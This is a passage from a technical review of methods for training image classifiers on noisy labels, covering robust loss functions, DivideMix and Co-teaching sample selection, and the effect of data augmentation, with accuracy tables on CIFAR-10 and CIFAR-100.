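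With generalised cross-entropy, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels balance at a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, so the correct labels dominate for much longer. With mean absolute error, they never balance, because the gradient from the correct labels is always four times as large.

A drawback of generalised cross-entropy is that it also reduces the influence of hard images with correct labels. If the network gives such an image's label a probability p of 0.01, the image contributes only 4% of the gradient it would under cross-entropy. The same is true of a mislabelled image with that p, because the loss depends only on p. Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version that ignores an image while p is below 0.5. They warn against using it from the start of training, when it would discard most of the data.

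Estimates of how much generalised cross-entropy lowers accuracy on clean labels vary widely. On clean CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 61.4% with generalised cross-entropy and 77.3% with cross-entropy, a gap of 16 points. On clean CIFAR-10, both losses reached 93.5%. The team chose its settings at 80% noise and reused them on clean labels, which may exaggerate the gap. Novello and Tonello's comparison table shows a gap of only 0.3 points on clean CIFAR-100, with 76.4% for generalised cross-entropy and 76.7% for cross-entropy.

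Symmetric cross-entropy, from the 2019 paper of that name, instead adds a second term to cross-entropy. This term, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the prediction and the label, giving −Σ p_k log y_k. The target y_k is zero for every class except the labelled one, and log 0 is infinite, so the method replaces it with a negative constant. The term then equals a constant times 1 − p. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that this makes it a variant of mean absolute error. Despite its name, the combined loss is not symmetric, because it still contains ordinary cross-entropy. The cross-entropy term keeps training fast but still pushes the model towards wrong labels at full strength.

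The benefit of symmetric cross-entropy also varies between experiments. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Liu and colleagues list 62.3% accuracy with symmetric cross-entropy and 48.2% with plain cross-entropy, a gain of about 14 points. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found 48.4% and 47.8% with the same noise rate and architecture, a gain of less than 1 point.

### Forward correction

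Forward correction compares the label with the network's prediction of the noisy label, not of the true class. With T as the transition matrix, the loss for label k is −log Σ_j p_j T_jk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, write its gradient with respect to the scores as **p** − **q**, where q_j is the probability that the true class is j, given both the prediction and the label:

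q_j = p_j T_jk / Σ_c p_c T_ck.

In a three-class problem with 30% symmetric noise, a network might assign probabilities of 90% cat, 5% dog and 5% truck to a cat image labelled "dog". Cross-entropy pushes the dog score up with strength 0.95. Under forward correction, **q** is 76% cat, 20% dog and 4% truck, so the strength falls to 0.15.

This weaker push is still towards the wrong label. The loss on this image is 1.73, and it would drop to 0.36 if the network predicted "dog" with certainty. Zhang and Sabuncu made the general point that forward correction, even with the true matrix, has the same minimum as ordinary cross-entropy if the correct label is the most likely one in every class and the network can memorise the training set.

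*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) confirms this in experiments with the exact matrix. Test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell to the same poor level as without correction. Researchers had mostly blamed such failures on errors in estimating the matrix.

In the experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, which also used the exact matrix, the late decline was much smaller. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs and compared four versions of forward correction:

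| Dataset and noise | Full training | Early stopping | Mixup and early stopping | Full training with margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 68.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 87.5 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 54.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 24.9 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 31.8 |

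Early stopping improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.6 points. The stopping epoch was chosen on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise and used everywhere, so these gains may understate how far accuracy fell from its true peak. The table has no run with plain cross-entropy, so it is hard to tell whether the correction or the rest of the training kept the final accuracy high.

The paper adds a margin term. When **q** favours a class other than the label, the term pushes that class's score above the highest score of any other class, and it pushes harder when **q** clearly favours one class over the next most likely. The term raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.0 points over full training. Mixup and early stopping together gave about half to three quarters of that gain without a new loss. The margin term also depends on the matrix. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75.4% with the true matrix and 71.6% with one of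 the estimated ones.

### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularisation to preserve what the network learns before it memorises. For each training image, the method stores a target **t**, a running average of the network's past predictions:

**t**(new) = β **t**(old) + (1 − β) **p**, with β between 0 and 1.

It then adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss of each image:

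loss = −log p_y + λ log(1 − **p**·**t**).

The product **p**·**t** multiplies each class's current and stored probabilities and adds the results. It is near 1 when both predictions confidently favour the same class, which makes the penalty strongly negative and the loss low. If the network learned early that an image shows a cat, switching its prediction to the wrong label "dog" would raise the penalty.

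Suppose that in a two-class problem the prediction and the target both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and λ is 2. If the label is "dog", the cross-entropy gradient pushes the cat score down with strength 0.9 and the penalty's gradient pushes it up with strength 0.8, which leaves a push of 0.1 towards the wrong label. If the label is "cat", cross-entropy pushes the score up with strength 0.1 and the penalty adds 0.8. The penalty therefore removes most of the influence of wrong labels and keeps correct ones contributing after the network has learned them, whereas generalised cross-entropy only reduces the influence of wrong labels.

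The method works only if the early predictions are mostly right. If wrong labels form a pattern that the network learns early, as with the clustered errors described above, the target would contain the same mistakes and the penalty would reinforce them.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with other losses, taking some of the figures from earlier work. All the networks are ResNet-34s, and the accuracies are in per cent:

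| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% sym. | CIFAR-10, 80% sym. | CIFAR-10, 40% asym. | CIFAR-100, 40% sym. | CIFAR-100, 80% sym. | CIFAR-100, 40% asym. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 53.8 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction | 83.3 | 54.6 | 83.6 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 34.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 29.2 | 47.2 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 87.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 25.9 | 69.3 |
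| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2 | 73.9 | 90.1 | 68.3 | 29.8 | 73.3 |
| The same, cosine schedule | 91.4 | 80.7 | 90.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 73.7 |

Early-learning regularisation has its largest advantage under asymmetric noise, where generalised cross-entropy is less accurate than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. The advantage almost disappears on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise, probably because the network's early predictions are too often wrong to make good targets. Forward correction's results on CIFAR-100 may be weak because a matrix with 10,000 entries is hard to estimate.

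The last row changes only the learning-rate schedule, lowering the rate along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, this added 6.8 points, more than the gap between early-learning regularisation and symmetric cross-entropy. The other losses in the table were not tested with this schedule.

### Adding Mixup and weight averaging

Liu and colleagues call their full method ELR+. It adds Mixup, weight averaging and a second network to the penalty. Weight averaging here means that a running average of the network's weights produces the targets, and each of the two networks learns from targets computed by the other. They tested every combination on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, keeping the penalty in all of them:

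| Networks | Additions | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 90.8 | 72.5 |
| One | Weight averaging | 92.1 | 76.5 |
| One | Mixup | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| One | Both | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| Two | None | 91.9 | 73.5 |
| Two | Weight averaging | 93.0 | 80.1 |
| Two | Mixup | 93.5 | 84.8 |
| Two | Both | 93.7 | 88.6 |

At 80% noise, Mixup added 8.9 points to a single network and weight averaging added 4.0. Together they added 14.7 points, 1.8 more than the sum of their separate gains. With two networks, Mixup added 11.3 points and weight averaging added 6.6, but together they added 15.1, which is 2.8 less than the sum.

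The change of sign is partly a ceiling effect. With two networks, Mixup removed 42% of the errors and weight averaging removed 25%. If each had removed the same share when used together, the remaining error would have been 11.4%, which is what Liu and colleagues measured. With one network, the same calculation gives 15.9%, but they measured 12.8%. The two regularisers therefore reinforced each other with one network but worked independently with two.

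Every run in the ablation includes the penalty, so it cannot show what Mixup and weight averaging would achieve with plain cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues' comparison with other methods gives a partial answer. At 80% noise, it lists best accuracies of 62.9% for cross-entropy and 71.6% for Mixup without the penalty. Mixup therefore added 8.7 points to cross-entropy, close to the 8.9 it added to early-learning regularisation. These gains are only roughly comparable, because the cross-entropy figures come from earlier work and are the highest at any epoch, but there is no sign that the penalty makes Mixup redundant.

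The same comparison shows how much the choice of epoch matters. At 80% noise, ELR+ reached 91.1% accuracy when Liu and colleagues selected the network on separate validation images, while DivideMix reached 93.2% at its best epoch. At its own best epoch, ELR+ reached 93.3%.

### Logit clipping and label smoothing

A network memorises a wrong label by giving it a high probability, so another approach is to limit how confident the network can become. Logit clipping does this by treating an image's logits, the scores before the softmax, as a vector and scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a limit τ. With τ = 5, the highest possible probability is 96% for ten classes but only 61% for a hundred, because the remaining probability is spread over many more classes. The same τ can therefore be much more restrictive on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, where it may have little effect.

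Clipping also bounds the loss. For ten classes and τ = 5, cross-entropy cannot exceed about 7.5. This should reduce the influence of mislabelled images for the same reason that mean squared error does. However, a tight limit also prevents the network from fitting correct labels confidently.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues fixed the length of the score vector to keep new, unbounded losses stable, and compared this with batch normalisation of the scores. Fixing the length worked better for all three of their losses under a cosine learning-rate schedule. When they kept the learning rate constant until a single late drop, one of the three did better with batch normalisation, so the better way to limit the scores can depend on the schedule.

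Label smoothing limits confidence by changing the target. With smoothing s and K classes, the labelled class gets a target of 1 − s + s/K and every other class gets s/K. For s = 0.1 and ten classes, these are 0.91 and 0.01, so cross-entropy pushes the probability of the labelled class back down whenever it exceeds 0.91.

Symmetric noise, which redraws a fraction s of labels at random from all the classes, has the same effect on the average target as label smoothing with parameter s. Smoothing noisy labels therefore weakens the average signal further, and can help only by discouraging memorisation. Negative label smoothing uses a negative s, which raises the target of the labelled class above 1 and makes the others negative. If 40% of labels are redrawn, smoothing with s = −0.67 exactly cancels the effect of the noise on the average target. However, with negative targets the loss keeps falling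 as the other probabilities approach zero, so it has no lower limit.

Novello and Tonello report 83.0% accuracy for negative smoothing and 77.7% for cross-entropy on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, which contain human labelling errors. On clean labels, the accuracies are 94.9% and 92.9%. Some of the gain therefore appears without label noise, as one would expect from an ordinary regulariser or differences in training.

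### Loss design in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still starts from the problem that Ghosh and colleagues identified. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes mean absolute error as noise-tolerant but hard to optimise, and builds new families of losses from simple one-variable functions.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all K labels. Doing this to cross-entropy gives the unhinged loss, −z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K, where z_k is the score of class k. They proved that this is essentially the only convex loss that is symmetric and treats all classes alike. It is also the limit of negative label smoothing as the smoothing rate s goes to −∞, if the loss is rescaled to keep its size constant.

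The gradient of the unhinged loss never changes with the prediction. In the example with 80 correct and 20 wrong labels, the correct ones keep a four-to-one advantage throughout training, as they do with mean absolute error. But mean absolute error ignores images that the network gets badly wrong, while the unhinged loss continues to use images that the network already gets right. The α-MAE loss mixes mean absolute error with the unhinged loss. On CIFAR-100 with a cosine schedule, it reached 74.0% accuracy with clean labels, about 3 points below cross-entropy. At 60% symmetric noise it reached 56.4%, against 29.0% for cross-entropy and 3.8% for mean absolute error.

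The new loss solves the problem of slow training, but its results still depend heavily on the schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues switched to a constant learning rate with a late drop, and adjusted some other settings, these CIFAR-100 accuracies changed as follows:

| Loss | 80% symmetric: cosine | 80% symmetric: late drop | 40% asymmetric: cosine | 40% asymmetric: late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
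| Cross-entropy | 14.7 | 21.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 21.5 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| α-MAE | 29.9 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 65.0 |

At 40% asymmetric noise, α-MAE was worse than cross-entropy under the cosine schedule but 16 points better with the late drop. At 80% symmetric noise, switching from the cosine schedule to the late drop improved the older generalised cross-entropy by 17 points and put it slightly ahead of α-MAE.

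Novello and Tonello propose a different approach, posterior maximisation, whose losses reward a high score for the given label and penalise the scores of all classes. Different penalty functions give different losses, including cross-entropy, and all of them recover the correct label probabilities with unlimited data. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, their best version reached 74.9% accuracy with a ResNet-34, compared with 73.9% for early-learning regularisation and 59.3% for cross-entropy. At 60% noise, early-learning regularisation was more accurate, with 86.1% against 84.2%.

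These recent papers document augmentation poorly. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same augmentation for every method they compared, but do not say what it was. Lemire Paquin and colleagues built on an earlier paper's code, and their table of training settings includes weight decay, batch size and schedule but not augmentation. Novello and Tonello describe their networks and optimiser but do not list any augmentation. The comparisons within each paper may be fair, but they do not show whether a better loss still helps when augmentation is stronger.

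Novello and Tonello tested their losses inside ProMix, a much stronger training procedure that trains two networks and gradually selects images whose labels appear correct. With its usual cross-entropy loss, ProMix reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, and replacing that loss with their best version raised this to 96.2%. The replacement removed 16% of the errors within ProMix, compared with 38% in ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, the same replacement left ProMix's accuracy at 69.4%, and another version of their loss lowered it to 64.4%.

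## DivideMix with its data augmentation removed and strengthened

ProMix, the procedure in which Novello and Tonello tested their losses, is a sample-selection method. These methods try to identify wrong labels during training and stop using them. Most rely on the small-loss criterion. A network fits correct labels first, so an image whose loss is still high after a few epochs is more likely to be mislabelled.

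### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks of the same design, starting from different random weights. In each batch, each network selects the images on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains only on those. Over the first ten epochs, the proportion of images selected falls from 100% to the proportion of labels that are correct. With 50% noise and batches of 128, each network then selects 64 images per batch.

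The two networks select training images for each other because a network that selects its own tends to repeat its mistakes. Once it selects an image with a wrong label, training on that image lowers the image's loss, so the network selects it again. A second network with different weights makes partly different mistakes and may filter that image out.

Han and colleagues used a nine-layer network with dropout and batch normalisation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten epochs, averaged over five runs. Pair noise is asymmetric noise that affects every class.

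| Noise | Cross-entropy | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50% symmetric | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| 45% pair | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

At 50% symmetric noise, selection by a single network accounts for 22 of the 25 points gained. The second network matters more under pair noise, where it adds 14 points.

Co-teaching requires the noise rate, but discarding a larger share of images than that can work better. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, discarding 50% of each batch gave 91.3% accuracy, discarding 62.5% gave 98.6%, and discarding 75% gave 79.4%. Discarding more images removes more wrong labels, but eventually leaves too few images to learn from.

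### How DivideMix works

DivideMix discards suspicious labels but keeps the images. It starts with a warm-up that trains its two networks on all the labels with cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. Under asymmetric noise, the networks fit wrong labels so fast that most losses are soon near zero. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty on confident predictions during warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

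After warm-up, every epoch begins by dividing the training set. DivideMix computes each image's loss ℓ and fits a mixture of two bell curves to all the losses. If curve 1 has the lower mean, the estimated probability that an image is correctly labelled is

w = a₁N₁(ℓ) / [a₁N₁(ℓ) + a₂N₂(ℓ)],

where N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the curves at ℓ, and a₁ and a₂ are the estimated shares of images belonging to each. Images with w of at least 0.5 form the labelled set, and the others lose their labels. At 90% noise the threshold is 0.6. The fit estimates the size of each group, so the method does not need the noise rate in advance. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the division made by the other.

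DivideMix then gives each image a new target. For a labelled image, the target is w**y** + (1 − w)**p**, where **y** is the given label and **p** is the network's prediction averaged over two augmented copies of the image. For an unlabelled image, the target is the average of both networks' predictions. It then sharpens each target by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which turns a 70–30 split into 84–16.

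Suppose a cat image labelled "dog" gets into the labelled set with w = 0.6, and the network predicts 90% cat and 10% dog. The blended target is 64% dog, and sharpening raises that to 76%. Blending therefore weakens a wrong label that passes the selection, but the target can still favour that label.

The last step is MixMatch, a method for training on labelled and unlabelled images together. It applies Mixup to each image and a random partner from either set, giving the original image at least half the weight. The loss is cross-entropy for the labelled images plus λ_u times the squared error for the unlabelled ones, with a further term that discourages the network from assigning all images to one class. At test time, DivideMix averages the predictions of the two networks.

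Li and colleagues chose λ_u for each noise rate on a small validation set. On CIFAR-10 they used 0 at 20% noise, 25 at 50% and 80%, and 50 at 90%. At 20% noise, unlabelled images therefore affect the classification loss only as Mixup partners for labelled ones.

At low noise, Mixup accounts for much of DivideMix's performance. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, Li and colleagues report a best accuracy of 95.6% for Mixup alone and 96.1% for DivideMix. The gap in last accuracy is wider, 92.3% against 95.7%, because Mixup does not prevent the network from memorising wrong labels late in training. At 90% noise, the best accuracy is 52.2% for Mixup and 76.0% for DivideMix.

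### DivideMix without augmentation

Nishi and colleagues varied the augmentation in DivideMix and kept its other settings, apart from a smaller batch size in some experiments. Besides removing augmentation, they tried adding one fixed augmented copy of each image to the training set, and drawing new changes every time an image is used. They also tested a method of their own, Augmented Descent, which draws two separate sets of augmented images. DivideMix uses one set to compute losses and targets and the other to update the weights. The best accuracies under symmetric noise were:

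| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.94 | 27.58 | 52.24 | 7.99 |
| One fixed weak copy | 90.86 | 31.22 | 57.11 | 7.30 |
| One fixed strong copy | 90.56 | 35.10 | 55.15 | 7.54 |
| Weak, one set | 96.10 | 76.00 | 77.30 | 31.50 |
| Strong, one set | 96.54 | 70.47 | 79.89 | 40.52 |
| Weak for judging, weak for learning | 96.27 | 36.05 | 78.90 | 30.33 |
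| Strong for judging, strong for learning | 96.47 | 81.77 | 79.79 | 38.85 |
| Weak for judging, strong for learning | 96.33 | 91.88 | 79.50 | 41.20 |

Without augmentation, DivideMix scored lower than plain cross-entropy did in the earlier table (86.8% at 20% noise and 42.7% at 90%). Those cross-entropy runs probably used crops and flips, as is standard. DivideMix's two networks, loss-based selection and MixMatch therefore did not make up for the missing augmentation. This version probably still had one strong regulariser, because MixMatch includes Mixup.

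Most of the benefit came from changing the images differently each time. A fixed, weakly augmented copy added 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, while fresh crops and flips added 10.2. This fits the idea that augmentation hinders memorisation, since a network can memorise a second fixed copy almost as easily as the original.

The gains look much larger at 90% noise partly because there is less room for improvement at 20%. On CIFAR-10, weak augmentation removed 72% of the errors at 20% noise and 67% at 90%. Replacing it with the weak–strong combination removed only 6% of the remaining errors at 20% noise but 66% at 90%. On CIFAR-100, the same change removed 10% and 14%, so strong augmentation had a large benefit in only one of the four settings.

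Li and colleagues also tested DivideMix "without augmentation" and found a much smaller drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they reported 95.3% accuracy at 20% noise and 73.9% at 90%, while Nishi and colleagues reported 85.94% and 27.58%. The two teams probably removed different things. Li and colleagues explain that augmentation helps by making the averaged predictions more reliable and consistent, which suggests that they may have dropped only the averaging over augmented copies and still trained on cropped and flipped images.

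AutoAugment uses some outside information, because its developers chose the image transformations using 5,000 images from the original dataset. To check whether this mattered, Nishi and colleagues replaced it with RandAugment, which picks transformations at random and has only two settings to adjust. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, accuracy was 89.6% with RandAugment and 91.9% with AutoAugment, so most of the gain over the original 76.0% does not depend on how AutoAugment's transformations were chosen. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, RandAugment reached 36.8% accuracy and achieved a little over half of AutoAugment's gain.

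### Strong augmentation during warm-up

The timing of strong augmentation matters most at high noise. Nishi and colleagues compared a weak warm-up with a strong one, using the weak–strong combination afterwards in both cases:

| Dataset and noise | Original DivideMix | Weak warm-up | Strong warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 94.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
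| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 93.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 76.0 | 91.9 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 74.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 60.2 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 31.5 | 41.2 | 17.3 |

This probably happens because heavy augmentation shrinks the difference in loss that DivideMix uses to separate correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. Rotated and recoloured images are harder to learn, so after a short warm-up the network has not yet fitted many of the correct labels. Nishi and colleagues tested this at 90% noise by applying strong augmentation to a growing share of batches and plotting the losses at epoch 20. Too much strong augmentation raised the losses of correctly labelled images and lowered those of mislabelled images,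 narrowing the gap between them.

A simple calculation shows why this does more harm at 90% noise. Suppose that the losses of correct and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, and that the method selects every image below the midpoint between their means. On CIFAR-10, a nominal 20% noise leaves 9,000 wrong labels and a nominal 90% leaves 40,500. The share of wrong labels among the selected images is then:

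| Distance between the means | 20% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 8.9% | 65.5% |

The same blurring leaves the labelled set fairly clean at 20% noise but mostly wrong at 90%. DivideMix's actual figures would differ because its cut-off also depends on the estimated group sizes, but the problem is the same. When the group of wrong labels is large, even a small error rate lets many of them into the labelled set.

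After a warm-up with weak augmentation, strong augmentation does less damage because DivideMix can evaluate the images in their weakly augmented form. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, this gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 81.8% when both evaluation and training used strong augmentation. The two versions differ by less than 2.5 points in the other three settings in the augmentation table.

In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues measured the loss gap during ordinary warm-up on CIFAR-100 as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability peaked and then fell as the network memorised labels, and it was much lower at higher noise. The best time to end the warm-up is hard to find without clean labels.

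Pretraining DivideMix's networks on the CIFAR-10 images without labels gave 93.6% accuracy at 90% noise, close to the 91.9% from strong augmentation. This is not training from scratch, but it supports the view that DivideMix's weakness at this noise rate comes largely from its warm-up.

Nishi and colleagues did not test whether a longer warm-up with strong augmentation would restore the gap. If the network simply learns more slowly from heavily altered images, ten epochs may be too few, and the problem would be the combination of strong augmentation and a short warm-up.

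### Transfer to other methods

Nishi and colleagues also added strong augmentation to two other noise-robust methods, again after a weak warm-up. Co-teaching+ is a version of Co-teaching that trains on images where the two networks disagree. M-correction fits a mixture to the losses and blends each label with the network's prediction, and it also uses Mixup. These are the best accuracies at 20% noise:

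| Method | CIFAR-10: original | CIFAR-10: strong | CIFAR-100: original | CIFAR-100: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching+ | 59.3 | 60.6 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| M-correction | 94.0 | 93.9 | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 96.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 |

On CIFAR-10, no method gained more than 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, M-correction gained 4.8 points and DivideMix 2.2, while Co-teaching+ lost 0.6.

The Co-teaching+ result is weak evidence that augmentation does not help selection, because the method performed badly before the change and a well-trained version might respond differently. The baseline of 59.3% on CIFAR-10 is 30 points below the 89.5% that the same paper lists for Co-teaching+ in its main comparison. Nishi and colleagues attribute such differences to the network architecture and the way the noise was generated.

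They also tried strong augmentation during the warm-up of Co-teaching and reported a very large drop in accuracy, but gave no figure. This agrees with the DivideMix results at 90% noise.

### The 36.05% result and run-to-run variation

In the augmentation table, DivideMix reached 76.00% on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise with one set of weakly augmented images but only 36.05% with two separate weak sets. This drop is hard to explain, because both versions use the same kinds of augmentation. Separating the sets does not always reduce accuracy, since the strong–strong and weak–strong versions also separate them and reached 81.77% and 91.88%. Nishi and colleagues also printed the 36.05% figure in the published conference version, without comment.

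The 76.00% matches the result that Li and colleagues published and was probably copied from their paper, so differences in code or batch size could contribute to the gap. Training at 90% noise may also sometimes fail by chance. The weak–weak run ended at 23.50%, and the run with a strong warm-up ended at 10.0%, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

Nishi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell whether a failure came from the augmentation or an unlucky start. The same uncertainty applies to the gap between 35.3% accuracy with strong warm-up and 91.9% with weak warm-up, but that finding has more support because strong warm-up also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80% and 90% noise.

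Zheltonozhskii and colleagues ran DivideMix five times on CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, and the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.09 points. At 95% noise, it rose to 0.75 points for best accuracy and 2.21 points for last accuracy. But their networks were pretrained, so the losses of clean and mislabelled examples were much better separated from the start. Networks trained from scratch could therefore vary far more at 90% noise.

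At 20% noise, the differences between the five versions with fresh augmentation are too small to rank them from single runs. All five scored between 96.10% and 96.54% on CIFAR-10, and with 10,000 test images, the sampling error of a single accuracy near 96% is about 0.2 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites a finding that some random seeds differ by 1.3 points in standard CIFAR-10 training, though that is an extreme difference.

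Nishi and colleagues did not vary Mixup separately, and they tested strong augmentation with plain cross-entropy only at 20% noise, so we cannot measure an interaction at high noise. DivideMix gained 16 points with strong augmentation at 90% noise, but we cannot tell whether this came from better selection or whether a standard network would have gained as much.

### Sample selection in 2025 and 2026

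Researchers have recently questioned the assumption that a small loss early in training indicates a correct label. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (2025), Yuan, Feng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. They divided the 20,000 mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000 by how early the network learned their wrong labels, then trained new networks from scratch on the 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one group at a time. The group with the earliest-learned wrong labels reduced test accuracy the most.

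These labels are often plausible, such as "ship" for an airplane above a large area of sea. In an early network's internal representation, 54% of such images lay closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true one, compared with 5% of other mislabelled images. To remove them, Yuan and colleagues check the early selection with a later version of the network. They drop an image if this network confidently predicts a class other than its label and the loss barely changes when the pixels change. This also removes some correctly labelled images, but they argue that this matters little because easy images are plentiful.

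Other methods use each image's training history instead of its current loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how predicted probabilities change. The true class usually gains probability fastest during early learning, which can help keep correctly labelled images that are hard to learn. *ChronoSelect* (2025) combines the trend in the loss with the consistency of past predictions and adds a boundary group between clean and noisy images.

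A single loss threshold can also discard whole classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. In some rare classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. Experiments on CIFAR don't reveal this problem because its classes are equal in size.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, give each class its own threshold for counting an image as clean, which adapts during training. They replace the unbounded loss with a score between 0 and 1, so they can apply the threshold within each batch, without DivideMix's extra pass over the training set. An image also counts as clean if its ten nearest neighbours share its label and have high scores on average. They treat a remaining image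 as belonging to none of the classes if the model's predictions for two augmented copies of it differ strongly.

On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, their seven-layer network averaged 43.5% accuracy over the last ten epochs of five runs, compared with 15.2% for Co-teaching and 35.2% for the best competing method. The comparison does not include DivideMix, whose own reported 59.6% comes from a larger network.

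Sun and colleagues, too, combine selection with other techniques: they use an EMA of the weights to produce targets, penalise inconsistent predictions, and smooth labels so strongly that the labelled class gets a target of only 0.4. The 8-point lead over the next method therefore cannot be credited to better selection alone.

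## Nineteen augmentations tested on a standard network

When augmentation improves DivideMix, the gain could come from better selection or from better training of the networks. Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, also tested augmentation without any noise-robust method. They trained an 18-layer residual network with 13 classical image changes, such as crops, flips, rotations and inverted colours, and with six newer techniques. The six were AutoAugment, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) and AugMix (which blends several altered versions of the same image).

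Their baseline had no augmentation at all, whereas most published cross-entropy baselines include crops and flips. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise:

| Augmentation | Best | Last | Best minus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.50 | 18.25 | 23.25 |
| Mixup | 44.26 | 20.47 | 23.79 |
| AutoAugment | 46.71 | 19.62 | 27.09 |
| Horizontal flip | 48.46 | 18.90 | 29.56 |
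| CutMix | 50.24 | 22.05 | 28.19 |
| Random crop | 58.66 | 27.28 | 31.38 |
| Crop, translation and shear | 55.14 | 46.62 | 8.52 |
| Crop and Mixup | 61.64 | 49.08 | 12.56 |
| Crop and CutMix | 63.37 | 50.05 | 13.32 |
| Crop and AutoAugment | 64.10 | 56.76 | 7.34 |
| Crop, Mixup and AutoAugment | 65.08 | 60.77 | 4.31 |
| All basic transformations | 10.52 | 10.00 | 0.52 |

The paper defines symmetric noise inconsistently. Its wording allows a redrawn label to be the true one, but its formula does not. The experiments more likely followed the wording, because DivideMix reached 93.1%, close to the 93.2% that Li and colleagues reported under that definition.

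The 177.84% relative improvement over the baseline reported in the abstract is for CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, where crops, CutMix and AutoAugment together raised best accuracy from 8.27% to 22.96%. This is a gain of 14.7 points, and the relative figure is so large only because the baseline is so low. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, the best combination gained 23.6 points, a relative improvement of only 57%.

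Augmentation also helped about as much at low noise as at high noise. On CIFAR-10, combining crops, Mixup and AutoAugment cut errors at the best epoch by 48% with 20% noise, 47% with 50% noise and 40% with 80% noise. No run used clean labels, so much of this gain could be the ordinary benefit of augmentation.

### Crops and memorisation

Random crops were the most useful single augmentation at 80% noise, adding 17 points to best accuracy. But the network still memorised noisy labels, and accuracy fell by 31 points after its peak. No single augmentation kept final accuracy above 28%.

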